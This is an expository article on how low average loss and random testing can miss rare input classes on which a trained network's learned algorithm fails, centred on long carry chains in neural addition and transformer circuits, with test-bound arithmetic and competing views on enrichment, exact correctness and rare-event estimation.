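# Whether low average loss can hide rare inputs on which a learned algorithm is wrong

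## What average loss measures and what it can miss

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by feeding it batches of examples and adjusting the weights a little after each batch, so that its outputs move closer to the right answers. Training reduces the loss, a score for each example that is zero for a perfect output and grows as the output gets worse. The finished network follows a procedure that it learned in training and that nobody wrote. The usual evidence that this procedure is right is a very small loss, averaged over many examples.

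Low average loss can hide errors on a task with an exact rule, such as adding two whole numbers. A network can get almost every random sum right and still be wrong on an entire family of sums, if those sums almost never come up at random.

### Definitions

*Average loss* is the training error measure averaged over inputs from a stated distribution. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, write it as

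$$L_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\,[\ell(z,\theta)],$$

where θ stands for the weights, z for an example (a question with its right answer), ℓ for the loss on that one example and μ for the probability distribution that examples come from. There are 10²⁰ ten-digit sums, and nobody can run a network on all of them, so developers take the mean over a random sample instead. With n independent examples the sample mean usually lies within something of the order of 1/√n of the true average.

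Average loss is defined over a distribution of inputs, so the same network has one average loss on random sums and another on sums from a shop's accounts. The *test distribution* is the one an evaluator draws test inputs from, and the *use distribution* covers the inputs the system receives in service.

When a network writes its answer digit by digit, the loss on each digit is normally −ln q, where q is the probability the network assigned to the correct digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add using this loss averaged over the digits of each answer. A network can do fairly well on individual digits but seldom get a whole sum right, so *exact-match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the whole answer is right, is a stricter measure. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026),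 in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, measured both kinds of accuracy on small transformers whose design lets researchers extract the learned computation as Python code. Their baseline for addition got 75.12% of output tokens (units of output, such as digits) and 2.73% of whole answers right.

Exact-match accuracy is also an average over a distribution, so it too can hide errors on rare inputs. An *input class* is a set of inputs with a structural property in common. For example, Quirke and Barez sort addition questions by the calculation they require: some need only column-by-column sums, some also need a carry, and some need a carry to cross a column whose digits add up to 9. A *rare input class* is one with very low probability under the distribution used for training or testing. Work on classifiers uses a related concept, the error slice, which *Error Slice Discovery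 via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines as a subpopulation whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a set threshold.

The *learned algorithm* is the procedure that a trained network carries out, which may differ from the intended one. György and colleagues give an example in which the two rarely disagree. The intended rule takes two m-bit binary numbers and outputs 1 when the left number is at least as large as the right. Suppose a learner instead arrives at a rule that outputs 1 only when the left number is strictly larger. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which for random inputs has probability 2⁻ᵐ (about one in a million at m = 20, and about one in 10¹⁵ at m = 50). Although both rules are simple and output 1 about half the time, György and colleagues prove that no learning method can reliably distinguish them using random examples until it has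 seen on the order of 2ᵐ examples.

### Why exact rules make good test cases

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016), which studied a network built to learn arithmetic, pointed out that simple algorithms have a well-defined output for every conceivable input. People cannot disagree about the answer to a sum as they might about what a blurred photograph shows. An experimenter can generate as many inputs of any class as the experiment needs, check the answers by computer, and work out on paper how often the class occurs among random inputs.

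If the task is small enough, the experimenter can also check every input. In one task from Lee and colleagues, a program must label each value in a list with the number of times it appears. One of their programs labelled every list in a sampled test correctly, but a verification tool then found that it labelled seven copies of the symbol 4 with sixes instead of sevens. They then ran a second model of the same configuration on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values over six symbols. It was wrong on 42 of them, all containing a value that appeared six or seven times. A sample of 1,000 lists drawn uniformly at random from these would miss all 42 about 88% of the time.

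An exact rule also allows a stricter standard than low average loss. György and colleagues contrast average loss with a criterion they call exact learning, which uses the worst case over inputs instead of the expectation, so a single wrong answer among 10²⁰ sums counts as failure.

### How a class adds to the average

Divide all possible inputs into classes that do not overlap. Let class i have probability pᵢ, and let Lᵢ be the average loss within it. Then

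$$L=\sum_i p_i L_i .$$

For any network and any way of dividing the inputs, a class of inputs with probability p on which the network is always wrong contributes p times its own average loss to the overall average. If the measure is the share of wrong answers, the class contributes p.

Total failure on a rare class can therefore fit inside a loss that looks like perfection. Say that p is one in a billion, and that on this class the network gives each right digit a probability of only one in a million. The loss there is 13.8 per digit, which is enormous, and the class adds about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to the average. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, stopped training their networks at losses of around 2 × 10⁻⁸. (They had deliberately put extra long carries into the training data, so that particular class weighed far more in their average than it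 would have in random sums.)

The formula also limits the loss on each class. No term in the sum is negative, so Lᵢ can be at most L/pᵢ. If the overall error rate is one in a million, the error rate on a class that makes up a thousandth of the inputs is at most 0.1%. For a class rarer than one in a million, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. During training, each class contributes to the adjustment of the model's weights in proportion to its probability, so a very rare class contributes almost nothing. This counts as harmless in statistical learning theory, György and colleagues explain, because inputs too rare to appear in training are also unlikely to appear in a test from the same distribution.

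An average can combine high accuracy on some inputs with near-total failure on others. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on a function from the Collatz problem in number theory, which sends an odd number to a later odd number in its sequence. A model that read and wrote numbers in base 11 got 37% of random inputs right. It was at least 96% accurate on inputs that leave a remainder of 1, 9 or 11 when divided by 16, and under 1% accurate on the rest. Odd numbers have eight possible remainders when divided by 16, so these three cover about 37.5% of random inputs, which is close to the model's overall accuracy.

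Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, distinguish relative error, the fraction of inputs the algorithm gets wrong, from absolute error, the number it gets wrong. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so a guarantee that limits errors to a fixed fraction can still allow exponentially many wrong answers.

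### How rare a long carry is

In column addition, for example, a column produces a carry by itself when its two digits add up to 10 or more. If they add up to 9, the column only passes on a carry from the right, because 9 plus 1 is 10, which leaves 0 in that column and carries the 1 to the next. If they add up to 8 or less, an incoming carry stops there. A *carry chain* is a carry produced in one column that passes through one or more further columns whose digits sum to 9. In 5555555555 + 4444444445 = 10000000000, the units column produces a carry and the other nine columns all pass it on.

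Two random decimal digits make 100 equally likely pairs. Of these, 45 add up to 10 or more and 10 add up to exactly 9. The columns of a random sum are independent, so the chance that a given column produces a carry which then passes through the next k columns is

$$0.45\times 0.1^{k}.$$

For ten-digit numbers and a carry from the units through all nine other columns, k is 9 and the probability is 4.5 in 10 billion. An evaluator needs about 6.7 billion random tests to have a 95% chance of including at least one such sum. A million random tests have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of including one. The class still contains 45 billion different sums.

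In binary addition, a column produces a carry only when both bits are 1, which has probability 1/4. It passes on an incoming carry when exactly one bit is 1, which has probability 1/2. The chance that a column produces a carry that then passes through k more columns is therefore 1/4 × 2⁻ᵏ, or 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾.

| Further columns the carry passes through | Probability, decimal | Random tests for a 95% chance of one case | Probability, binary | Random tests for a 95% chance of one case |
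|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 66 | 1 in 8 | 23 |
| 3 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,700 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 670,000 | 1 in 128 | 380 |
| 9 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.7 billion | 1 in 2,048 | 6,100 |
| 20 | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 4.2 million | 12.6 million |

Published figures differ from these in ways that can mislead. Price and colleagues, whose networks do fail on long carries, give the binary probability as 2⁻ᵏ, which leaves out the 1/4 chance that the carry arises. Their conclusion that random tests will not reveal a failure to carry beyond about 20 bits holds either way. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) gives 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ because its k includes the column that produces the carry. Quirke and colleagues put the frequency of the "deepest-cascade class" in ten-digit questions at about 3 × 10⁻⁴. This is close to the frequency of a carry that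 starts anywhere in the sum and passes through at least four columns, about 2.7 × 10⁻⁴. It cannot be the frequency of a carry through every column, which is some 700,000 times rarer.

Random tests of addition exercise carrying all the time but hardly ever exercise long chains of carries. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (2008) gives the chance that a carry leaves the j-th column from the right, whether it started there or further right, as ½(1 − 10⁻ʲ) when two random decimal numbers are added. That is 0.45 at the units, 0.495 at the tens, and nearly one half in every later column. Using longer test numbers lengthens the chains only slowly. Izsak and Pippenger cite a result from the computer scientist Donald Knuth that the longest chain in a random sum of two n-bit numbers averages about log₂ n − 0.67 columns, counting the one that produces the carry. This is about six columns for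 100-bit numbers and a little over nine for 1,000-bit numbers.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose an evaluator runs N random tests and the network passes them all. If its true error rate on the test distribution is q, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

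The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. This rule has a long history in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, if their sample has more than 30 patients.

Some authors report 3.7/N instead. This figure comes from an ordinary 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero failures the lower end is zero, and no error rate can be below that, so the upper end has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. The 3.7 is −ln 0.025. Quirke and colleagues use this version, giving an upper limit of 3.69 errors per million for networks that made no mistake in a million questions. The one-sided 95% limit would be 3.0.

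Both bounds require the tests to be independent draws from one distribution. The evaluator must also fix the number of tests beforehand, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) stresses when applying the same formula to false alarms from detectors of AI-written text. In that setting, showing a false-alarm rate below one in a thousand takes 2,995 documents without a false alarm. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over repeated tests, not the probability that this particular network's error rate lies below the bound. Lower error rates take proportionally more tests to demonstrate, so very small failure probabilities need very many trials, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes.

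The restriction to the sampled distribution matters most here. A network that adds ten-digit numbers perfectly, except that it is always wrong when a carry runs through every column, would pass a million-question random test with probability 99.955%. The bound of 3.7 per million would be correct for random sums, but it would not apply to sums from another source. A million random six-digit sums have one chance in a million of including 999,999 + 1, whereas a counter that goes up by one from zero is certain to reach it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that wide use of language models can similarly turn low-probability events into eventual certainties.

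An evaluator who already suspects that the algorithm fails on sums with long carries can do much better by drawing the tests from that class. If three thousand such sums produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for the class falls to one in a thousand. The difficulty is knowing which class to draw from.

### Rare inputs, longer inputs and adversarial inputs

Discussions of these failures often run together three situations that call for different evidence.

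A rare input inside the training range has the same length and format as the training examples and a small but positive probability under the training distribution. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tests such inputs, although it labels the test "out-of-distribution". It trains models on random numbers from 0 to 999, then tests them on sums of numbers in the same range with the largest possible carry in every column. The models stay generally accurate. But such a test need not contain long carry chains. In 999 + 999, every column produces a carry on its own, so a network can get the sum right without tracking a carry across several columns.

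An input longer than any in training has probability zero under the training distribution, so it contributes nothing to the average loss in the decomposition above. Failure on it shows that the learned algorithm does not extend to that length, though the model may still be perfect at the trained length. This problem can overlap with failure on rare inputs. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) examines models on 20-digit sums, longer than those they trained on, and finds almost all the errors on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row. Careful test design can separate the causes of failure. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) takes models trained on two-digit sums and tests them first on the same values in a three-digit layout, then on true three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, such as 241 + 320, and then on ones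 with such a carry, such as 289 + 173. A model that fails on the first set has a problem with the format, whether or not it also has one with carries.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a model, but so slightly that it is nearly indistinguishable from a real one. Price and colleagues found their networks' arithmetic failures "reminiscent" of these, but the resemblance is limited. A small change to a photograph doesn't change its correct label, which makes the error striking, whereas a small change to a sum can change every digit of the correct answer. For example, 5555555555 + 4444444444 is 9999999999, and raising the last digit of the second number by one gives 10000000000. The rules of addition also define the class of such sums in advance, so nobody needs to search around a known input to find one.

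## Four views of rare failures

Researchers agree that a low average loss can hide total failure on a rare class of inputs, because rare inputs contribute little to the average. They disagree about how much such failures matter and what to do about them. They hold four broad views, and some papers support more than one.

### Average performance is the right measure

Most machine learning runs on this view without arguing for it. To judge a network, developers draw inputs at random and average the loss over them, a habit that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, call "so natural that it is rarely questioned". (They go on to question it.)

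The theoretical argument comes from statistical learning theory. As Price and colleagues summarise it, low training error guarantees low error on new inputs if those inputs come from the training distribution and the training examples outnumber the network's weights. A clean test on fresh random inputs gives a similar assurance however many weights the network has.

The practical argument is that harm depends on frequency. Suppose that class i has probability pᵢ, that the network gets a fraction eᵢ of it wrong, and that each error there costs cᵢ. The expected harm per use is

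$$H=\sum_i p_i e_i c_i .$$

If every error is equally bad, so that every cᵢ equals c, this measure is c times the overall error rate. A developer then does more good by fixing an error that turns up once in a thousand uses than one that turns up once in a billion. To account for disasters, a developer can give a larger cᵢ to errors they consider far worse than others, and the measure is still an average.

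Charton and Narayanan conclude that their Collatz networks do better than accuracy suggests. Exact-match accuracy treats a near miss the same as nonsense, but the networks seldom produce nonsense. When the most accurate networks are wrong, their answers are usually close to the right number. The weaker networks mostly do the right arithmetic but repeat a step the wrong number of times.

A predictable error can still be large. Some of these answers are two, four or eight times too large, though such errors may be easy to catch. The right answer in this task is always odd, so a check for even numbers would flag all of them. Charton and Narayanan still call their results disappointing, because every network learned to handle only some of its inputs.

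### Rare failures are gaps in the training data

On this view, a network fails on long carries because its training data contains too few of them, and the remedy is to add more. Quirke and colleagues trained small transformers, identified the questions that the early ones got wrong, and changed the training data generator to produce those questions more often. For long carries, they altered some of the sums so that chosen columns added to 9. Most of the resulting networks made almost no errors.

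There are good reasons to expect this to work. Transformers can represent the right procedure, so the obstacle is finding suitable weights. Where a task has an exact rule, a developer can also easily generate as many examples of any known class as training requires, whereas random data contains a rare class only in proportion to its probability.

Quirke and colleagues examined the internal workings of their accurate networks. Every one that could add contained the same basic circuit (a set of components that carry out identifiable steps of a computation), which included a general mechanism for carrying. This suggests that enrichment, which raises the share of known rare cases in the training data, teaches a network more than a longer list of special cases.

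*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) supports the same view with a simpler task. A flip-flop is a one-bit memory. The networks process a long string of instructions, in which some write a 0 or a 1 to the memory and many have no effect. At each read instruction, the network must output the bit written last. Training transformers on rare kinds of string reduced errors far more than any other remedy tested, including larger networks and longer training on ordinary strings.

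The network also has to be big enough. Quirke and colleagues found that giving a network with one layer (a single round of processing) more examples of long carries sped up its training but did not lower its final loss, while adding a second layer did lower it. The claim is therefore that a network with enough capacity will learn the rare cases that its developers know about and add to its training data.

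### An algorithm must be right everywhere

Price and colleagues argue that a good enough learning method, given enough examples, should arrive at the "true" algorithm, which is correct on all conceivable inputs, not only those common in training. By this standard, a network that fails whenever a carry passes through enough digits has learned some procedure other than addition, even if it rarely disagrees with addition on random inputs.

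Liu and colleagues also set the bar at perfection, and count any network with less than 100% accuracy as making reasoning errors. Part of their argument is that larger computations reuse small steps. Flip-flops linked together can simulate a wide class of simple machines, so a network that parses language or does arithmetic may depend on the same one-bit memory many times over. If a step fails with probability ε at each use, and the failures are independent, the chance that n uses all succeed is

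$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

A step that fails once in 10,000 uses looks excellent on its own, but a computation that uses it 10,000 times has only a 37% chance of avoiding any failure. The damage can be smaller than this because some failures may not change the final answer. A perfect test score is also possible on this task. Liu and colleagues got one with a recurrent network, an older design that processes its input one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes.

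Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, turns the demand for perfection into a test. The evaluator gives the model every problem of the smallest size, then every problem of the next size, and continues until the model makes a mistake. The *zero-error horizon* is the largest size up to which it answers everything correctly:

$$\mathrm{ZEH}=\max\{n : T_n\subseteq C\},$$

where Tₙ is the set of all problems of size n or less and C is the set that the model gets right.

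Sato mainly argues that a random sample can miss inputs on which a model fails, and that in safety-critical work a single such failure can be fatal. Accuracy also depends on the range of problems the evaluator happened to choose, whereas the zero-error horizon depends on where the model first fails. The test also produces a specific failing input that anyone can try. Unlike an adversarial example, this input is often short and ordinary. People rarely use a language model just to multiply two small numbers, but Sato points out that such products come up within longer reasoning, where one mistake can make the conclusion wrong.

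Sato acknowledges three drawbacks. The horizon applies to one exact prompt, and rewording the prompt can change it. A single error on a small problem reduces the horizon to almost zero. The number of problems also grows quickly with n, since there are n² products of two numbers from 1 to n and 2ⁿ strings of n bits.

When a large model gives a product that is off by exactly 20, with the units digit right, Sato takes this as a sign that the model has the rules of multiplication but made a mistake in applying them. Price and colleagues, by contrast, take systematic failure on long carries as evidence that the network never learned the true algorithm.

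### Rare failures need a probability

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from the difficulty of removing rare failures. Developers usually try to remove them through adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause bad outputs and then train the network on those inputs. But training on the inputs that one search method finds generally gives only weak protection against those that another finds. Wu and Hilton therefore propose a "more modest goal" of estimating how likely a bad output is. They base their case on the weakness of the available methods, not on a proof that rare failures are impossible to remove.

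Given a model M, an input distribution D and a property C that equals 1 for a bad output and 0 otherwise, the quantity to estimate is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,C(M(x))=1\,].$$

As with long carries, random sampling almost always misses a very rare event, and so gives an estimate of zero for its probability. Another method samples from a different distribution, in which the bad output is more common, and then corrects for the change. This still requires finding inputs that cause the bad output. Wu and Hilton hope for methods that extrapolate from the network's internal values, because these might work even when nobody can find a failing input.

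Good estimates could also help to prevent failures. Later work from the Alignment Research Center, the research organisation where Wu and Hilton worked, explains how. It is by Wu and colleagues (a different Wu, again with Hilton). An event can be so rare that ordinary training never samples it, but so harmful that it contributes more to the expected harm than any other event. Training then does nothing to make it less likely. If developers could calculate the event's probability from the network's weights, they could train the network to reduce that probability without ever seeing the event happen. So far the method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as a key challenge.

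*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that an estimate that is too low can miss a real failure, while one that is too high can cause false alarms and waste auditors' effort. The best method therefore depends on which mistake does more harm.

### Where the views are compatible

These views are largely compatible. A person can believe that an algorithm must be right everywhere and that enrichment is the best way to get there, as the work of Liu and colleagues suggests. A person who cares about average harm can also accept most of the case for estimation. Wu and colleagues try to estimate an expected loss themselves, but they object to relying on random samples when rare, high-loss events make up much of it.

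An evaluator could exhaustively check small problems and estimate the failure rate on larger ones. The right standard also depends on the stakes. Sato accepts that unreliable three-digit multiplication might be fine for everyday shopping, but treats it as a warning sign in critical work.

### Where they disagree

One dispute is over whether better data and larger models remove the failures. Enriching the training data with rare inputs worked for Quirke and colleagues, and for Liu and colleagues on flip-flops. Price and colleagues also added long carries to their training data, but their networks still usually failed on carries longer than the training numbers could contain. Supporters of enrichment can reply that those longer carries were missing from the data as well. But then developers must repeat the remedy for every new length, which suggests that the network has not learned to add.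 Charton and Narayanan gave their Collatz networks more of the rare inputs, and most did no better or got much worse, although rebalancing the data had helped in Charton's earlier work on greatest common divisors. Developers would need to know in advance whether their task is one where enrichment helps.

The approaches also differ in whether an evaluator can find the failures without knowing the right algorithm. Quirke and colleagues enriched their data with "all known edge cases", and the rules of addition make long carries an obvious place to look. Hard cases are much harder to list when nobody knows the rule. Sato's test doesn't need such a list, but it does need the right answer to every problem. Wu and Hilton's method needs neither, as long as someone can recognise a bad output from the output alone. Someone can recognise a forbidden word this way but not a wrong sum, because 1,000 is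 the right answer to only some questions. Wu and colleagues expect that, with more work, their approach can often handle losses that depend on the input too.

The views also differ on whether inputs that are rare in tests are also rare in use. Anyone who relies on average test performance has to assume that they are, at least roughly. More precisely, if no input is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, the error rate in use is at most K times the error rate in testing. A low average in testing is good evidence when K is close to 1, but K can be very large. In random tests, only 4.5 in 10 billion ten-digit sums have a carry that starts in the units column and passes through all the rest. If one sum in a thousand has such a carry in use, K is at least 2.2 million.

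Wu and Hilton expect shifts of this kind, especially when people choose inputs to cause a failure, as with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a language model's safeguards. Shifts can also happen without an attacker when a larger computation reuses a small step, because the inputs to that step then come from the rest of the computation and may look nothing like the ones in the test.

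## Addition and the failure on long carries

The clearest cases of a network failing on a rare input class come from addition. The oldest experiments used a network design that few people use today, but they measured the failure directly. Later work on a very small transformer explains how such a failure can arise.

### The Neural GPU

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the Neural GPU, a network for learning arithmetic from examples. It stores the whole question in a grid of numbers, with one position for each symbol, and applies the same small update repeatedly. Each update changes a cell using only that cell and its neighbours. The number of updates equals the number of symbols in the question, so a longer sum gets more computation and a carry has time to travel from one end to the other.

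Kaiser and Sutskever trained the network on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, and found no errors in addition or multiplication. Each result was the best of 729 training runs with different settings and seeds. (A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its training data.) Usually only a few of the 729 networks worked at 2,000 bits.

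Adding random 2,000-bit numbers produces few long carries, so it tests carrying less severely than their length suggests. By Knuth's estimate, the longest carry chain in such a sum averages about ten columns. A network that dropped every carry after 20 columns would still get only about one in 2,000 of these sums wrong.

A year later, Price and colleagues tested Neural GPUs on sums built to contain long carries. On random sums with numbers far longer than those in training, their networks got every digit right more than 99% of the time. But most of the networks failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 columns in binary, or about six in decimal.

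Carries at those two limits are almost equally rare. A carry through 20 binary columns and a carry through six decimal columns each start from a given column in between one in a million and one in five million random sums. This suggests that the limit depends on how often the training data shows a carry of that length. The binary limit could also be due to the length of the training numbers, which had 20 digits, so no carry in training could go further. That does not explain the decimal limit, which is well short of 20 digits.

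A score above 99% could not have revealed the problem. About 0.43% of random 100-digit decimal sums contain a carry that passes through four or more further columns. A network that got all of those sums wrong and every other sum right would score 99.57%.

When Price and colleagues added long carries to the training data, the resulting network usually handled a carry of length 20 but not one of length 30. They do not say whether the network worked in decimal, where this would be a large improvement on six columns, or in binary, where it would be almost no improvement.

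### The same network from 1,121 seeds

Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network 1,121 times with different random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each network began to fail more than half the time. This length was 7 to 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with hardly any in between. For about 1% of all the networks it was 52 or more, and the highest was 112.

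The gap between the two groups suggests that training produced two kinds of procedure, one of which passes a carry much further than the other. Ordinary testing would hardly distinguish them. A network that fails whenever a carry passes through seven or more columns gets about four in a million random 100-digit sums wrong. An evaluator would need some 700,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of including one of these sums.

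Retraining until a good seed turns up is not a practical remedy. Price and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that finding a network that could carry across 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs. (Fitting a power law to the shares that lasted to 33 and to 52 gives a few million, which is still far too many.)

### Small numbers with many zeros

Multiplication had similar gaps. A network with less than 1% error on random 100-digit decimal numbers failed much more often on products that need long carries. It also had trouble with very small numbers padded with leading zeros. For example, it could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 came after 99 zeros. One network got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong when they were padded this way.

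In the published examples of these errors, the answers to the padded forms of 2 × 1, 2 × 2, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4 end in 07, 14, 21 and 28, which would be right if the first number were 7 instead of 2. Each answer also has a block of stray digits further to the left. The padded forms of 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 came out right.

Two random 100-digit strings both begin with 99 zeros with probability 10⁻¹⁹⁸, so a random test would almost certainly not include such a pair. But a program that stores numbers at a fixed width would routinely produce them.

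Networks trained from different seeds failed on different padded pairs. Price and colleagues point out that averaging several networks would therefore remove these errors. But all the networks failed on long carries, and averaging cannot correct an error that every network makes.

### A transformer that looks two columns back

Quirke and Barez examined how a one-layer transformer adds two five-digit numbers. The model reads the question from left to right and writes the six-digit answer starting with the leading digit. It saw at most 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions in training, so it could not have memorised all the answers.

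People add from the right because each column needs the carry from the column before it. A network that writes the answer from the left needs the carry before it has written any of the digits in the columns that produce it. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 099999, but 44444 + 55556 is 100000. Changing the last digit of the question changes the first digit of the answer, which the network must write straight after the equals sign.

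Let sᵢ be the sum of the two digits in column i, with the units as column 0, and let cᵢ be the carry into that column. The correct rule for the next carry is

$$c_{i+1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_i\ge 10,\\ c_i & \text{if } s_i=9,\\ 0 & \text{if } s_i\le 8,\end{cases}$$

with c₀ = 0. The answer digit is the last digit of sᵢ + cᵢ. A correct procedure therefore has to follow a run of 9s to its end, however long it is.

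The network uses three attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. To produce the thousands digit of the answer, each head looks at one pair of digits:

- One head reads the two thousands digits and finds the last digit of their sum.
- Another reads the hundreds digits and finds whether they add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less.
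- The remaining head reads the tens digits and finds only whether they add up to 10 or more.

This makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez believe the rest of the layer works as a lookup table that gives an answer digit for each combination, though they did not prove this by experiment.

To test the heads, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time with its average value. On questions with no carries, replacing the head that adds the digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing either of the others raised it only to 0.08. For the thousands digit, the head that reads the tens mattered least overall. This fits its supposed job, because a carry from the tens affects the thousands only when the hundreds digits add up to 9.

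The network also works out each answer digit separately. When Quirke and Barez disabled all the heads at one step of the calculation, they mostly spoiled a single digit of the answer. So the network does not build up a carry as it goes along. In the rule above, when sᵢ = 9 it only checks whether the next column to the right produces a carry by itself, instead of using the true carry cᵢ.

That check is enough for 45 + 55. The tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 10, so the network detects the carry, writes 1 as the hundreds digit, and gets the correct answer, 100.

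In 445 + 555 the carry starts in the units again, but the tens and the hundreds each add up to 9. For the thousands digit, the network detects that the hundreds add up to 9 and checks whether the tens produce a carry by themselves. They do not, so it writes 0 where the answer needs a 1. The carry comes from the units, one column further than the network checks.

### One sum through the published pseudocode

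Quirke and Barez published this procedure as pseudocode. The table applies it to 555 + 446, with a zero in front of each number to make room for a fourth answer digit. The last column gives the result of a simpler procedure that looks only one place to the right.

| Answer digit | Sum of its own column | Sum one column to the right | Sum two columns to the right | Carry found | Digit written | Correct digit | Digit if looking only one column back |
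|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Tens | 9 | 11 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 11 | none | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pseudocode gives 0001. The correct answer is 1001, so three of the four digits are right and the result is off by a thousand. (One line of the pseudocode contains what must be a slip. It requires the position of the previous column to be greater than 0, which would ignore every carry out of the units. The matching lines require it to be at least 0, and the table follows them.)

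The later paper by Quirke and colleagues illustrates the same network's failure with the same sum, but gives the network's answer as 0901, which is what the simpler procedure in the last column produces. Its summary of the earlier work also leaves out the check for columns that add up to 9. Without that check, the network would fail on 45 + 55, but Quirke and Barez report that it can do this sum.

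Error rates can help to decide between the two accounts. A procedure that looks two columns back fails on exactly those sums in which a carry passes through two or more further columns. In a five-digit sum such a carry can start in any of three columns, so the failure rate on random sums is

$$3\times 0.45\times 0.1^2=0.0135,$$

or 13,500 per million. Looking only one column back would give about 174,000 errors per million. Quirke and colleagues trained a new one-layer network to reproduce the earlier result and counted 12,621 errors in a million questions. Assuming the questions were random, that is close to the prediction for two columns and nowhere near the one for a single column. The answer 0901 is therefore best read as a simplified illustration.

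The measured rate is slightly lower than predicted, and the difference is larger than chance would explain. The network may do better on the leading digits. Quirke and Barez noticed that it uses extra computation for the first two digits of the answer, but they did not work out how.

One table in the original paper is hard to reconcile with this account. The final loss it lists for the whole class of questions where a carry must cross a 9 is below 0.001, lower than the loss for questions with no carries. Quirke and Barez call these figures "not very informative" because the classes had very different frequencies in the training data. Their training curves, however, show a high and unstable loss for carries that cross several 9s.

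### Low loss, but not near zero

This network illustrates the mechanism well, but its average loss did not hide the failure. The reproduction had a final loss of 0.094, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 91% for each correct output symbol. The two-layer networks in the same paper reached losses millions of times smaller. The error rate of 12,621 per million is also easy to detect, because 240 random sums have a 95% chance of including at least one error.

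The same kind of procedure could hide its failures much better if it looked further back. For n-digit numbers, a network that looks k columns back, with k at least 2, has a failure rate of about

$$(n-k)\times 0.45\times 0.1^{k}.$$

For ten-digit numbers, this error rate is 3.6% when k is 2, about 0.3% when k is 3, and about two in a million when k is 6. Each further column removes at least nine-tenths of the remaining errors, so the next column has fewer left to remove. A network with k = 6 would make almost no errors in a random test but would still be wrong every time a carry passed through six or more columns. Most of the decimal Neural GPUs failed on carries of about this length, although nobody has shown that they used this procedure.

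Quirke and Barez suggest that their small network lacked the time and computing resources to handle every kind of carry, and so learned the common kind. They had already added extra long carries to its training data, so a lack of examples was probably not the main obstacle. A second one-layer network, with a different seed, a different training method and a plus sign in front of its answers, had the same weakness.

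In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) also found that depth matters. One-layer networks never became perfect at adding three-digit numbers, whereas all six two-layer networks did. In the two-layer networks, the first layer adds each pair of digits and separates sums of 10 or more from smaller ones, with 9 as a special case. The second layer determines which columns need a carry and adds it. When Kruthoff disabled the part that adds the carry, the networks still got most digits right where no carry was due, but they were usually off by exactly one where a carry was due.

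Kruthoff's main experiments used only sums below 1,000, in which a carry from the units can cross at most one column whose digits sum to 9. Perfect accuracy on these sums shows that two layers can handle a short carry chain, but not whether the same networks could handle a long one. Most of the deeper networks that Quirke and colleagues later trained on enriched data could handle long chains.

Letting the network write out its working also eases the difficulty. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026) reports that a transformer doing multiplication reached 78% to 89% exact-match accuracy across three seeds when it had to give the answer directly, even with plenty of examples at every number of carries. It reached 100% when it could write intermediate steps first.

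### Consecutive carries in longer numbers

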